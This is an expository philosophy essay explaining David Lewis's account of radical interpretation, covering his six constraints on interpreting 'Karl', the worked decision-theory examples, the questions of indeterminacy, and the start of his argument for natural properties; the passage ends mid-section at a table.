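# Lewis's radical interpretation and the role of natural properties in fixing what people believe, want and mean

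## The problem: from physical facts to a person's mind

Radical interpretation is the problem of deriving what a person believes, desires and means from the physical facts about that person alone. The American philosopher David Lewis (1941–2001) set out the problem in 1974 and returned to it over the next twenty years. He answered it with constraints on interpretations, which assign beliefs and desires to a person, or meanings to the person's words. A correct interpretation must represent the person as broadly sensible, given what he has seen and what he does. In 1983 Lewis argued that the constraints must also favor thoughts about natural properties, which are properties whose instances are objectively alike, as any two things with the same electric charge are.

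W. V. O. Quine raised an earlier version of this problem. He imagined a translator without a dictionary who hears a speaker say "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. According to *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the speaker's behavior fits "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" equally well, since wherever one is present so is the other, and Quine concluded that no fact settles which of them the word refers to. His student Donald Davidson replaced the translator with an interpreter who builds a theory of what all the speaker's sentences mean. Stalnaker (2004) notes in *Lewis on Intentionality* that Lewis's paper began as a response to Davidson. But Lewis starts further back, with a body in motion, whereas Davidson takes as given which sentences the speaker believes and asks what they mean.

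### Karl as a physical system

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, calls the person to be interpreted Karl and supposes that the interpreter knows nothing about his mind. The interpreter does have P, the whole truth about Karl as a physical system, past and present. P covers how he moves, what light and sound he absorbs and emits, and the mass and charge of every particle in him. It also covers which events in Karl cause which, and what his body would have done if different light had struck his eyes. These causal and counterfactual facts matter a good deal, since Karl will only ever do a tiny fraction of what he is disposed to do.

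The interpreter has to use P to solve for three unknowns. Ao is Karl's beliefs and desires as we would express them in our language, and Ak is the same beliefs and desires as he could express them in his. M is the meanings of Karl's sentences, chiefly their truth conditions (the circumstances in which they are true), but also what their parts stand for and how the parts combine.

Ao and Ak contain different information, as Lewis shows with the sentence "ownsnay isyay itewhay", Pig Latin for "snow is white". An interpreter might discover that the sentence expresses one of Karl's beliefs without knowing which one, or that Karl believes snow is white without knowing how he would say so, because only M connects Ao and Ak. Beliefs and desires vary in strength and change over time, so each entry in Ao or Ak includes a numerical strength and a time.

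P contains Karl's behavior only in raw form. It includes the fact that his fingers move along certain paths with certain forces, but not the fact that he signs a check, because signing a check involves intending something, and the interpreter has yet to work out his intentions. Twenty years later, in *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis addressed the difficulty that ordinary people can explain one another's kicks while knowing nothing of knee angles and foot velocities. He suggested a description in between raw movement and intentional action. When a footballer passes to a teammate, her body moves in a way that, given flat ground, normal gravity and a well-placed ball, would put the ball within the teammate's reach. Anyone can recognize that this is true of the kick, and it attributes no beliefs or aims to the kicker.

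The beliefs in Ao also differ somewhat from those that everyday belief reports describe. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis borrows the character Pierre, who has heard of a pretty city under the name "Londres". We say that Pierre believes London is pretty. If his surroundings had been different and the city he had heard of under that name had been Bristol, we would say he believed Bristol was pretty, even with everything in his head the same. Ao should contain the belief common to both cases, which guides what Pierre does.

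### How facts determine facts

Lewis asks, "how do the facts determine these facts?" He wants to know how the physical facts settle what a person believes, wants and means, not how someone could find this out. He speaks of a mighty knower who surveys all of P and works out the rest, but only to dramatize the question. It doesn't matter that real interpreters have too little data and too little patience. A position on a chessboard, together with the rules, settles whether the king is in check, even if nobody is looking at the board. Lewis wants to know what plays the part of the rules when physical facts settle facts about a person's mind.

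So if P fits two interpretations of Karl equally well, with every constraint in force, then what Karl believes is to that extent indeterminate, because the mighty knower has missed nothing. In ordinary inquiry, by contrast, one of two suspects may be guilty even if the detective's evidence fits both equally well. Quine's doubts about "Gavagai" were also constitutive. He claimed that there is no determinate meaning to know, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, not that meanings are hard to find out.

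Lewis's 1974 paper assumes, without argument, that the physical facts settle the mental ones. On this assumption, two Karls exactly alike with respect to P could not differ in what they believe, desire or mean. This holds even where interpretation is indeterminate, because two interpretations that tie for one Karl also tie for his double. Lewis calls this a minimal materialism. It is minimal partly because P may include the physics of astral bodies, if there are any, and partly because physical facts could fix the mental facts even if nobody could state the mental facts in the language of physics. In *Reduction of Mind*, he later illustrates the relation with a picture made of a million dots, each light or dark. The picture exists and has interesting features of its own, but it could not differ in any way unless some dot differed. Philosophers call this relation supervenience. In Lewis's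 view, the mind supervenes on the physical as the picture supervenes on the dots.

Not everyone will grant that. In a thought experiment by Frank Jackson, a scientist named Mary learns all of physics in a black-and-white room and then sees color for the first time. She seems to learn something, which suggests that the physical facts left something out. Lewis replies that Mary gains new abilities to imagine but rules out no possibility that her physics had left open. Readers who find this unconvincing can still go on with Karl, because Mary's case is about what experience is like. Beliefs and desires, as states that guide behavior, are much easier for a materialist to explain.

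Lewis himself raised a more awkward problem for the two Karls. In the postscripts he says that he had posed the question too individualistically, and he uses a pocket calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C, to explain why. In that model a certain hardware state counts as having the number 6099241494 in register 17, because of what the state does in calculators of that type. If one unit is manufactured with a defect that stops the state from doing its usual job, Lewis holds that the unit still has 6099241494 in register 17 when it is in that state. In the same way, Karl might believe himself a fool because he is in the state that plays the role of that belief in most people, even if it plays a different role in him. Strictly, then, the facts that fix Karl's mind include some facts about others of his kind, and two physically identical Karls could differ mentally if they belonged to different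 kinds. The correction is small in practice, because a state can fail to do its usual job only in exceptional cases; otherwise that job would not be its usual one.

### Why common sense supplies the constraints

Constraints can settle what Karl really believes only if they are more than rules an interpreter finds convenient. Lewis takes them from the theory of persons that everybody already uses. It includes many principles, such as that people mostly do what they think will get them what they want, and that they mostly believe what they see. Lewis claims that this theory defines the words "belief" and "desire".

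In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, Lewis (1972) uses a detective story to show how a theory can define its own words. A detective announces to a room of listeners that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a time bomb in the attic on Tuesday night, and Z received a lead pipe in the billiard room. The listeners have never heard these names before, but they understand them by the end because X is whoever did the things that X does in the story, and likewise for Y and Z. If they then learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did these things, they must conclude that X is Plum. If the detective gets a detail wrong, such as when Y went to the attic, the names still refer to the people who come close enough to fitting the story, but if nobody comes close, they refer to no one.

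Lewis thinks "belief" and "desire" work like "X" and "Y", with common-sense psychology as the story. In the 1974 paper, he separates the theory into a definition and a factual claim. The definition is that something counts as a person's system of beliefs, desires and meanings if and only if it more or less conforms to the theory's principles. The factual claim is that nearly every human being has such a system. The constraints get their authority from the definition, since a set of states that violated all of them would not be a system of beliefs and desires at all.

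It also explains why Lewis bars scientific discoveries from the constraints. Everyone shares these concepts, so the theory that defines them should be shared too, and a definition that included a laboratory finding would define something else. Lewis does allow decision theory, the mathematics of choice under uncertainty, because he thinks it merely organizes platitudes about belief, desire and choice. Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, collects passages from Lewis's letters and papers to show that he considered the mathematics an idealization and thought that, according to common sense, people have only a modicum of rationality.

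In 1972 Lewis proposed to find the common-sense theory of mind by collecting platitudes that everyone knows. By the time of *Reduction of Mind* he thought the theory was tacit, like a speaker's knowledge of grammar. People can tell which explanations of behavior conform to it but cannot state its principles. A tacit theory can include principles that no ordinary person would volunteer, and a preference for natural properties would have to be one of them. But if the theory is tacit, it is also harder to check whether a proposed principle is part of common sense or only the philosopher's own view.

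### Worlds, probabilities and grue

After we identify which of Karl's states are beliefs and desires, we must still assign them contents, so that one counts as a belief about buses and another as a desire for tea. Following Lewis, Elliott compares this to assigning numbers to temperatures. We use numbers because the relations among them mirror the relations among temperatures, not because a hot stove represents the number 200. Similarly, we use contents because the relations among them mirror how mental states cause one another and behavior. Lewis builds contents out of possible worlds.

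A possible world is a complete way for things to be, down to the last detail. By a proposition Lewis means a set of such worlds, as he says in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*. The proposition that the buses are on strike is the set of all worlds in which they are. (He came to think that this leaves out first-person belief. Karl might be so confused as to think that he himself is a fool and that Karl is not. The simple version is enough for most purposes.)

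Degrees of belief are probabilities spread over the worlds. Suppose Karl is on his way to the bus stop, where there may or may not be a strike notice, and his probabilities are these:

| | Notice at the stop | No notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strike | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| No strike | 0.04 | 0.76 |

His degree of belief in a strike is the sum of the top row, 0.20.

Then he sees a notice. To update on this evidence, or conditionalize, he drops the worlds without a notice and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they add to 1. The probability of a strike becomes 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.04) = 0.80. Lewis defends the rule in *Why Conditionalize* with an argument about bets. Someone who plans to update differently will accept bets that together guarantee a loss. For Lewis, the trouble is that such a person holds two contradictory opinions about what the same transaction is worth, not that they lose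 money.

Expected utility combines probabilities with desires. Each world gets a score for how much Karl would like it: 10 if he waits and the bus comes, 0 if he waits during a strike, and 4 if he walks, whether or not there is a strike. The expected utility of an act is the average of its scores, weighted by probability. Before Karl sees the notice, waiting has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 = 8 and walking has 4. Afterwards, waiting drops to 0.2 × 10 = 2 and walking stays at 4, so he walks.

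In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis uses C for the subject's probability function before he receives his evidence and V for the function that assigns values to worlds. In this simplified picture, the pair is the interpretation. P includes the light from the notice entering Karl's eyes and his legs carrying him away from the stop, but not the numbers 0.16 or 10. The mighty knower has to work backwards from those physical facts to C and V.

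The remaining tool concerns what beliefs and desires are about. For Lewis, a property is any class of actual or merely possible things. The property of being a donkey is the class of all donkeys, including those in other possible worlds. Any class counts, however miscellaneous, so there are far more properties than any language could name, and any two things share infinitely many of them.

A famous example of such a property is "grue", introduced by the American philosopher Nelson Goodman. A thing is grue if it is green and first observed before a certain date, say 2100, or blue and not first observed before then. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue. A person who expects emeralds to go on being green and a person who expects them to go on being grue have the same evidence, but the second expects emeralds first seen in 2101 to be blue. We need a date to define "grue" in terms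 of "green" and "blue", but someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if first observed before 2100, otherwise green) would need a date to define "green", so the two properties are on a par when considered merely as classes.

Karl says that emeralds are green, and nearly everyone would say that he believes it. P includes how he would react if someone dug up a green emerald in 2101. His surprise, or lack of it, might show which of the two he had in mind, but that depends on what else the constraints allow an interpreter to say about him.

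## The six constraints of 1974

Lewis proposes six principles that a correct interpretation of Karl must satisfy, at least roughly. They overlap, some may follow from others, and he allows that he may have missed important ones. Each principle constrains one or more of four items: P (the physical facts about Karl), Ao (Karl's beliefs and desires as we would express them), Ak (the same beliefs and desires as he would express them) and M (the meanings of his sentences).

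To see what each principle rules out, suppose Karl takes an umbrella on his way out on a wet morning. He speaks Pig Latin, as in Lewis's own examples, and says "Ainray!" when it is raining.

| Principle | Constrains | An interpretation that violates it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Charity | P and Ao | Karl sees the rain through his window and is sure that the day is dry |
| Rationalization | P and Ao | Karl takes the umbrella, though he thinks it useless and hates carrying it |
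| Truthfulness | Ao and M | "Ainray!" means that it is dry, though Karl tries to say it only when it is raining |
| Generativity | M | The meanings of Karl's sentences form an endless list with no rules behind it |
| Manifestation | P and Ak, and slightly Ao | Karl would readily say "Ainray!" and has no reason to deceive anyone, but he does not believe it |
| Triangle | Ao, M and Ak | Karl believes that it is raining, and "Ainray!" means that it is raining, but he does not believe "Ainray!" |

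Charity and Rationalization matter most, because they connect Karl's beliefs and desires to the physical facts without any help from his language.

### Charity

According to Charity, we should represent Karl as believing what he ought to believe and desiring what he ought to desire. We have to use our own view of what that is, and someone might object that this is only our opinion. Lewis replies that it would be no better to go by an opinion we don't hold.

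In its crude form, the principle requires Karl's beliefs and desires to be the same as ours, so far as the other constraints allow. Lewis associates this with Davidson, whose interpreter tries to find the speaker consistent, "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". The crude form goes wrong when Karl's life has differed from ours. Suppose the only timetable he has ever seen misprints the 9:50 bus as 9:15. If we assign him our true belief about the bus, we make him out to be a worse reasoner, since he has had no reason to hold it. Lewis concludes that we should withhold beliefs Karl has had no reason to share and assign him the mistakes we would have made in his place.

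The improved form requires that there be one inductive method (a way of getting from evidence to beliefs) and one system of basic values for which all of the following are approximately true:

- The method leads from our evidence to our beliefs.
- The same method leads from Karl's evidence to the beliefs we assign to him.
- The values, together with our beliefs, yield our desires.
- The same values, together with the beliefs we assign to Karl, yield the desires we assign to him.

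Basic values concern what a person wants for its own sake. Karl's desire to catch the bus is not one of them, because he wants to catch it only to get to work.

People who share a method can still disagree sharply. When Karl saw the strike notice at the bus stop, his degree of belief in a strike rose from 0.20 to 0.80. Suppose we started with the same probabilities as Karl but arrive a minute later, after somebody has torn the notice down. Finding no notice, we lower our degree of belief to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.76) = 0.05. An interpretation that places Karl's opinion so far from ours is poor by the crude standard but perfect by the improved one, because the same method produced both opinions.

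Lewis does not say in 1974 what the method is. Elliott infers from his other writings that it would be close to conditionalization, the rule that Karl followed at the bus stop. The beliefs a person reaches by that rule depend on the beliefs they start with. Someone who starts out nearly certain that all emeralds are grue can conditionalize faultlessly on observations of thousands of green emeralds and still expect blue ones in 2101. So Charity must also constrain what Karl finds plausible before he has any evidence.

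Lewis includes the word "approximately" because training can change people's methods and values as well as their information. Karl, for example, may or may not have learned to avoid hasty generalizations or to like raw eel. If we knew from common sense exactly how training changes people, we could build its effects into the principle. Otherwise we have to ignore them and apply the principle less strictly.

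Taken literally, though, the improved form is too easy to satisfy. Karl's history of evidence differs from ours, so a single rule could lead us to our beliefs and Karl to any beliefs at all. For example, the rule could be "after a life like ours, conclude this; after a life like Karl's, conclude that umbrellas cause rain." Lewis must have in mind a method that treats different lives alike in some sense, but he does not say which. The difficulty resembles the grue problem, since in both cases we need a reason to dismiss a rule that fits every case so far and then departs from the pattern.

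Piper raises a different objection, to the shared values, in *The Belief-Desire Model of Motivation*. She argues that Lewis has no room for intrinsic values, because he makes value depend only on what individuals happen to desire, and most of those desires are not shared. Lewis could give up the word "intrinsic", since he only needs to distinguish what Karl wants for its own sake from what he wants as a means. The more serious question is how much people's basic desires have in common. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, the book that contains the chapter, Piper complains that assuming Karl is basically like us throws away information about how his motives really differ from ours, and those differences are what made the problem important. Lewis allows Karl to differ from us somewhat, for example by liking eel, but does not indicate how much, so it is unclear what Charity implies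 about a Karl whose upbringing taught him to prefer death to dishonor.

### Rationalization

Rationalization is the constraint that the beliefs and desires we assign to Karl should give him good reasons for what he does. In an example from Lewis, Karl's arm goes up, and we have to assign him beliefs and desires that would make this movement worthwhile.

Lewis makes this exact with decision theory. The options are a set of propositions about Karl's behavior at a given time, exactly one of which must be true: for example, that his hand closes on the umbrella, that it closes on the walking stick beside it, or that it does neither. P settles which one is true, and that proposition should have an expected utility at least as high as any of the others, relative to the beliefs and desires in Ao. In the version of decision theory that Lewis cites, the value of each world is weighted by its probability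 given the option.

As a precondition, Karl's beliefs and desires must be coherent enough for us to compare his options. If he prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea, no assignment of values to the three drinks will match his preferences, and none counts as the best.

The options describe raw movements, but Lewis also offers a version closer to Davidson's, in which the beliefs and desires give reasons for intentional actions, and P and Ao jointly determine what those actions are.

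The set of options also has to be "suitable", a word Lewis leaves unexplained in 1974. If we include "Karl flies to work", Karl may look irrational for walking. According to an explanation Elliott finds in later papers, each option should be something Karl can make true at will, and there should be no more specific way of doing it that he can also choose at will.

But an option that Karl could take may never occur to him, or he may be sure that he can't take it. In that case his options seem to depend on his beliefs, which we were trying to find out. Elliott discusses J. Robert G. Williams's extreme example of the option-fatalist, who is always certain that there is only one thing she can do, and then does it. If Karl were like this, anything he did would have the highest expected utility, because he would think it was his only option. Rationalization alone can't exclude this interpretation.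 Elliott replies that we can work out Karl's options and beliefs together, and that Charity will normally exclude the fatalist interpretation, since ordinary life gives nobody reason to believe they never have alternatives.

Critics have raised the same worry about Karl's evidence. We can learn from P what light entered his eyes, but what he sees may depend partly on what he expects to see. Elliott answers in the same way. For Lewis, a state counts as the experience of seeing something round partly because round things normally cause it and partly because it normally leads to the belief that something round is there. One interpretation has to assign both experiences and beliefs, so we don't need a finished theory of experience before we start on belief.

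Lewis expected only a modicum of rationality from people. A strict reading of Rationalization would make Karl perfectly rational, and it would then be hard to explain ordinary lapses such as forgetting why he entered a room. By 1994, as Elliott notes, Lewis was distinguishing two ways to be less than ideally rational. Karl's beliefs and desires might fail to affect his behavior in the usual way, or they might affect it in the usual way, which for human beings is only roughly rational. In the second case, an interpretation that attributes some confusion to Karl can be better than one that attributes none.

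### A perverse reason to take an umbrella

Rationalization permits some very strange interpretations. Suppose that Karl's only options are to take the umbrella or to leave it, and that he cares only about whether he gets soaked. Here are two interpretations:

| | Ordinary | Perverse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of getting soaked if he takes it | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Probability of getting soaked if he leaves it | 0.70 | 0.30 |
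| Value of staying dry | 10 | 0 |
| Value of getting soaked | 0 | 10 |
| Expected utility of taking it | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Expected utility of leaving it | 3 | 3 |

On the perverse interpretation, Karl thinks that umbrellas get people wet, and he wants to be wet. Taking the umbrella therefore has the same expected utility for him as it does on the ordinary interpretation. Changing only the belief or only the desire would alter his choice. If Karl had the strange belief but wanted to stay dry, taking the umbrella would have an expected utility of 0.5 and leaving it would have 7, so he would leave it. The figures are the same if he has the ordinary belief but wants to be wet.

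Charity counts against both the belief and the desire. P includes the many showers in which Karl has stood under an umbrella and his shoulders stayed dry, and no method that leads us to our beliefs about umbrellas would lead him from those showers to a credence of 0.95 that his umbrella will get him wet. None of the basic values we share with him would make a soaking on the way to work desirable for its own sake, either. If every umbrella Karl ever owned had funneled water down his neck, Charity would permit the strange belief, though the desire would still need some explanation. We can't learn about his past showers or basic values just from his taking the umbrella today. Rationalization requires only that the act fit the beliefs and desires Karl has at the time, however he came by them.

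A more ordinary alternative is that Karl doesn't care about the rain and uses the umbrella as a walking stick. Then it matters what he would have done if the forecast had been for sunshine. Elliott points out that the two principles, as Lewis words them in 1974, leave this out. Charity concerns the evidence Karl actually had, and Rationalization concerns what he actually did. But someone can be afraid of clowns all his life without ever meeting one, and a large part of having that fear is being disposed to run away if he did. Lewis corrected this in a 1980 passage, quoted by Elliott, where Karl's beliefs and values also have to fit how he would have been disposed to act if his experience had been different. P already contained the data needed for this, because it includes counterfactual facts.

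### Meaning and speech

The remaining principles bring in Karl's language. Truthfulness connects what his sentences mean to what he and the people he talks to believe and want. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Lewis thinks a community uses a language by following a convention of truthfulness and trust. Its members utter a sentence only if they believe what it means in that language, and they believe what others say. Each has reason to follow the convention because the others do.

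Lewis uses the example of "Ionlay!", which means that a lion is present. If M is right about that, Karl should have the following attitudes:

- He wants not to say "Ionlay!" unless a lion is present.
- He believes that the people he talks to want the same.
- When he hears "Ionlay!", he comes to believe that a lion is present.
- He believes that the others respond to it in the same way.
- He believes that they expect all this of him, or at least don't expect the contrary, and so on for further expectations about expectations.

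None of these attitudes is about meaning. Karl's desire concerns a sound and a lion, and we can attribute it to him without first deciding what the sound means. So we can use facts about his beliefs and desires to fix M without circularity.

Generativity constrains M alone. Karl could produce indefinitely many sentences, so M has to give their truth conditions by finite means, preferably with simple and uniform rules. Lewis suggests that the rules might also have to follow some standard format, and he lists three candidates without choosing among them: the kind of truth theory Davidson favored, Lewis's own kind of grammar, and a kind that some linguists were then developing.

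Triangle requires that if a sentence of Karl's has the same truth conditions as a sentence of ours, he should believe or desire what they express to the same degree, whichever sentence we use to describe his attitude. Lewis adds that the truth conditions must be rich enough. If M recorded only whether each sentence is actually true, "snow is white" and "Ionlay!", said in front of a lion, would have the same truth conditions, and Triangle would require Karl to be equally confident of both. We avoid this if M also covers circumstances that are not actual.

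According to Manifestation, Karl's beliefs, as he would express them, should normally show in what he is disposed to say, and he should normally strongly believe any sentence he could be brought to utter. His dispositions matter more than his actual remarks because most people never mention most of what they believe. The principle allows exceptions when Ao includes a special reason for Karl to be deceptive or secretive. It therefore constrains Ao a little as well as Ak, since an interpretation that allows a mismatch between Karl's words and his beliefs must also attribute to him a motive for hiding what he thinks.

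Lewis thinks there should be a companion principle for desires but admits he doesn't quite see how to state it. One difficulty is that people have no single way of expressing desires that corresponds to asserting what they believe. Karl may ask for the smaller slice of cake when he wants the larger one, and nobody would call it deception. If he says "I want tea", he is making an assertion, which most directly shows that he believes he wants tea. The interpreter therefore has to rely much more on Karl's actions as evidence of what he wants.

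Karl's speech still helps us interpret his beliefs about umbrellas. Suppose he says "Umbrellasyay eepkay ouyay ydray", which looks like Pig Latin for "Umbrellas keep you dry." On the perverse interpretation, he believes the opposite. A defender of that interpretation could say that Karl is lying, but would then have to find a motive for the lie, and for every similar remark that Karl makes or would make when he has nothing to gain.

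The defender might instead say that "ydray" means wet. But Karl also calls deserts, toast and clean towels "ydray". If the word means wet everywhere, then by Truthfulness he believes that deserts are wet, and Charity counts against that. If it means wet only in sentences about umbrellas, the rules of M need a special exception, and Generativity counts against that. So each repair to the perverse interpretation conflicts with another constraint. A more thorough defender could change the references of all of Karl's words at once so that the changes cancel out, which is the idea behind Putnam's argument.

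### Three methods

Lewis describes three ways in which the mighty knower might use the principles to get from P to everything else. Method 1 borrows from Davidson, whose own problem starts from the sentences that Karl believes. Lewis fits that problem into a longer procedure:

1. Fill in Ao provisionally by Charity.
2. Use the provisional Ao to set aside cases in which Karl may be hiding something, and then read off from his dispositions to speak which of his sentences he believes, by Manifestation.
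3. Revise the beliefs in Ao and fill in M together, in conformity with Triangle and with some balance between Charity and Generativity. This is Davidson's problem.
4. Use Rationalization to work out Karl's desires from his behavior and his revised beliefs, and Triangle to state those desires in his language.
5. Check whether the new Ao changes the result of the second step. If it does, go back to that step and repeat until the results are stable.

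Lewis doubts that Method 1 is adequate. It makes no use of Truthfulness, and it uses Rationalization to find Karl's desires but not his beliefs. It gives too much weight to what people say, and too little to language as a social practice and to what people's other behavior reveals about their beliefs. Davidson's problem may therefore be badly indeterminate taken alone, even if Lewis's full problem is not.

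The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates Lewis's point with a case from Davidson. A speaker regularly calls emeralds "blue". We can say that she means green by "blue" and is right about emeralds, or that she means blue and is wrong about them. Davidson holds that nothing in the world decides between these interpretations. But suppose she matches an emerald to a green paint chip and looks for a lost emerald among the green stones in a tray. Her behavior is evidence about what color she thinks emeralds are, and it does not depend on what she means by "blue".

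Lewis prefers Method 2, which uses evidence of this kind from the beginning:

1. Fill in all of Ao by Rationalization and Charity, using Karl's behavior and his life history of evidence.
2. Choose the M that makes Karl's attitudes about speech conform to Truthfulness and that satisfies Generativity as well as possible.
3. Fill in Ak from Ao and M by Triangle.

The first step treats Karl's speech like his other behavior. His saying "Ainray!" is a bodily movement to be explained by what he believes and wants, including what he believes about how his neighbors will react to the sound. Starting with attitudes also follows from Lewis's view of convention. On that view, a sentence gets its meaning from a pattern of beliefs and desires in a community, so those beliefs and desires have to be settled for the sentence to mean anything. Stalnaker notes that ten years later Lewis still thought it better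 to start with attitudes and go on to language, even in a paper where he discussed language first because Putnam had.

On Method 2, Manifestation becomes redundant. Suppose Karl says "Ionlay!". By Truthfulness, he wants not to say it unless a lion is present. By Rationalization, he does what he expects to serve his desires, so he probably believes that a lion is present. According to M, "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, so by Triangle he believes "Ionlay!". His remark thus shows what he believes in his own language, as Manifestation requires. The exception for deception follows too. If Karl wants a picnic spot to himself more than he wants to be truthful, then by Rationalization we should expect him to shout "Ionlay!" when he believes there is no lion.

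Lewis only hopes that Method 2 can solve its problems separately without losing anything. Perhaps it can't, because much of what people believe about ancient history or distant galaxies makes little difference to anything they do except talk, and it may be impossible to pin down those beliefs without also deciding what the talk means. In that case Lewis would fall back on Method 3, which he calls a non-method. The mighty knower tries every complete combination of Ao, Ak and M and keeps those that best satisfy all six principles together. This would be hopeless in practice, but Lewis says it would be no great defeat, since he is not looking for a practical method.

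### What remains indeterminate

None of this shows that only one interpretation will survive. Lewis says the principles themselves are neutral on the matter. He then classifies the ways more than one might survive and accepts two of them.

One indeterminacy concerns the parts of sentences. Even if M has the right truth conditions for every full sentence of Karl's language, there may be several good ways to divide the sentences into parts and give those parts meanings. Quine's "Gavagai" is an example. A grammar can treat the word as true of rabbits, which last through time, or as true of momentary stages of rabbits. With suitable adjustments elsewhere, both grammars give whole sentences the same truth conditions. In a 1975 passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Lewis said that we should be suspicious of any method that claims to settle objectively which grammar is right.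 In 1974 he left open the possibility that something stronger than Generativity might reduce this indeterminacy.

He also accepts indeterminacy of compromise, which arises when no interpretation satisfies every principle perfectly and there are several reasonable ways to trade one principle against another. Lewis mentions the confused desires of a compulsive thief. Such a thief might pocket a scarf, throw it away around the corner, and say sincerely that he never wanted it. He wanted to take the scarf if we give more weight to Rationalization, but not if we give more weight to what he says and to the oddness of wanting to steal something only to throw it away. Lewis's other example is the so-called definitions in physics. "Force equals mass times acceleration" might be a definition of force or a substantive claim about it, and the way physicists use the sentence may not fit either description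 exactly.

When the best interpretations of Karl conflict, Lewis (1983), in *Philosophical Papers*, says we can credit him only with the attitudes on which they agree or, "more daringly", with every attitude that any of them assigns. If they disagree about whether the thief wanted to take the scarf, the first option implies that there is no fact about whether he did, and the second that he both wanted to and did not want to. Lewis compares the choice to deciding what is true in a story that contradicts itself. He also notes that indeterminacy can come from the choice of Karl's kind. Interpretation depends on how states normally work in that kind, so it may matter whether the kind is all human beings or some narrower group, and we may have no clear way to choose.

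Lewis refuses to accept one kind of indeterminacy, in which two interpretations both fit all the constraints perfectly but differ about what Karl believes, what he desires, or when his sentences are true. He writes, "Here is the place to hold the line." He knows of no convincing example, and if someone proved that the known constraints allow two such solutions, he would conclude that some constraints are still missing. He calls this a credo, and he would sooner believe that philosophers have misconceived the whole problem than that two perfect solutions exist.

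No example could refute Lewis's credo, because he would treat any example as a sign of a missing constraint. But he can't invent constraints whenever he needs them. By his own account they come from the common-sense theory that defines "belief" and "desire", so any new one must already be part of that theory, even if nobody has put it into words. The umbrella example doesn't test the credo, because Charity already excludes the perverse interpretation. A test would need two interpretations that respect Karl's evidence and give him values we can recognize, but disagree about what he believes. Lewis would then have to find something in common sense that favors one of them. If he found nothing, it would be more reasonable to conclude that Karl's beliefs are indeterminate than to keep assuming there is a constraint that nobody can find.

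## Why rational behavior fits perverse beliefs and desires

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis argues that rationality alone does not determine what a person believes and wants. For any sensible interpretation of Karl that accounts for everything he does and would do in other circumstances, there is another that accounts for it all equally well but gives him appalling beliefs and desires. In 1974 Lewis had said that a perfect tie between interpretations would show that some constraint was missing, so he now needed to find that constraint.

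### Contents as labels for causal roles

By 1983 Lewis had regrouped his principles. Principles of fit now assign Karl's inner states contents that match their causal roles, meaning what typically causes the states and what they typically cause. Lewis says, for example, that an intention to raise one's hand should typically make the hand go up, and that Karl's beliefs and desires should typically cause that intention if they make raising his hand a good way to get what he wants. Experiences get their contents in the same way, from both their causes and their effects.

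On this view, Karl's state has the content that the buses are on strike partly because it makes him walk to work, not the other way round. Elliott contrasts this with a common picture in which a belief is something like a sentence in the head and has its effects partly because of what it means. Lewis makes no assumption about how the brain stores information. In a passage that Stalnaker quotes, he compares a page of writing with a map. You may be able to tear off a scrap of the page with only the information that Collingwood is east of Fitzroy, but any scrap of the map that shows this will show other things too. Since the brain might work either way, Lewis often prefers to assign content to Karl's whole system of beliefs and desires at once.

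The word "typically" refers to Karl's kind, as it did with the defective calculator. Elliott finds this idea in Lewis's first publication, from 1966, which considers a totally paralyzed man. The man doesn't wince or pull his hand away, but he is in pain if he is in the state that makes other people do so. To treat beliefs and desires the same way, we need more than an interpretation of one person at one moment. In his postscripts, Lewis describes a scheme that assigns attitudes to any member of the kind based on that member's total physical state. The best scheme is the one that does best across all members and times, including ways the members might have been but never were.

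So Karl may desire fame even if the state that makes most people seek out an audience makes him hide in the cellar. Lewis presents this as a compromise between the intuition that a mental state can sometimes fail to do its job and the intuition that Karl's mental states are intrinsic to him. A state could never fail if whatever it did in Karl counted as its job. On Lewis's view, the state itself belongs entirely to Karl, but the facts that make it a desire for fame are partly about other people. He adds that human wiring might turn out to vary so much that Karl's kind includes only Karl, as he is and as he might have been. Interpreting him through his kind would then make little difference.

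### C, V and fit

To find out how much the principles of fit can settle, Lewis uses a simplified model in which C, Karl's probabilities before he has any evidence, and V, the values he places on worlds, make up the whole interpretation. If there are finitely many worlds, we can define fit in four steps:

1. Let E be all the evidence Karl has received. His degree of belief in a world w is then C(w) / C(E) if E is true in w, and 0 if it is not.
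2. The value of an option B after E is the average of V over the worlds where E and B are both true, weighted by C. In symbols, it is the sum of C(w) × V(w) over those worlds, divided by the sum of C(w) over the same worlds.
3. C and V rationalize B after E if none of Karl's alternatives to B has a higher value after E.
4. C and V fit Karl if, for every E he might receive, E would put him in a state that causes behavior that C and V rationalize after E.

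The fourth step covers every life Karl might have led, including one in which he hears a forecast of sunshine instead of rain. The same C and V have to work in all of them.

Elliott thinks critics often miss that evidence and behavior are parts of a single causal role, so we can't score them separately and add up the results. He discusses a version of Lewis's theory by Anandi Hattiangadi in which three voters rank the candidate interpretations of Karl. Ms Charity looks only at Karl's evidence, Ms Rationalisation only at his behavior, and Ms Naturalness only at how natural the contents are. Elliott objects that none of them considers what Karl would have done if he had heard a different forecast.

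### Swapping worlds

Karl is in a café, where he can order soup or nothing. We can compare two possible worlds in which he orders soup. In the ordinary one, the soup is good and nothing else happens. In the nasty one, he enjoys the same soup, but as soon as he orders it, everything he will never observe turns nasty, and people he will never hear of live in agony. Throughout his life, Karl gets exactly the same evidence and does exactly the same things in both worlds.

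A sensible interpretation gives Karl the numbers on the left. The perverse interpretation exchanges the two worlds' pairs of C and V.

| | C, sensible | V, sensible | C, perverse | V, perverse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soup, ordinary world | 0.45 | 10 | 0.05 | −10 |
| Soup, nasty world | 0.05 | −10 | 0.45 | 10 |
| No soup | 0.50 | 2 | 0.50 | 2 |

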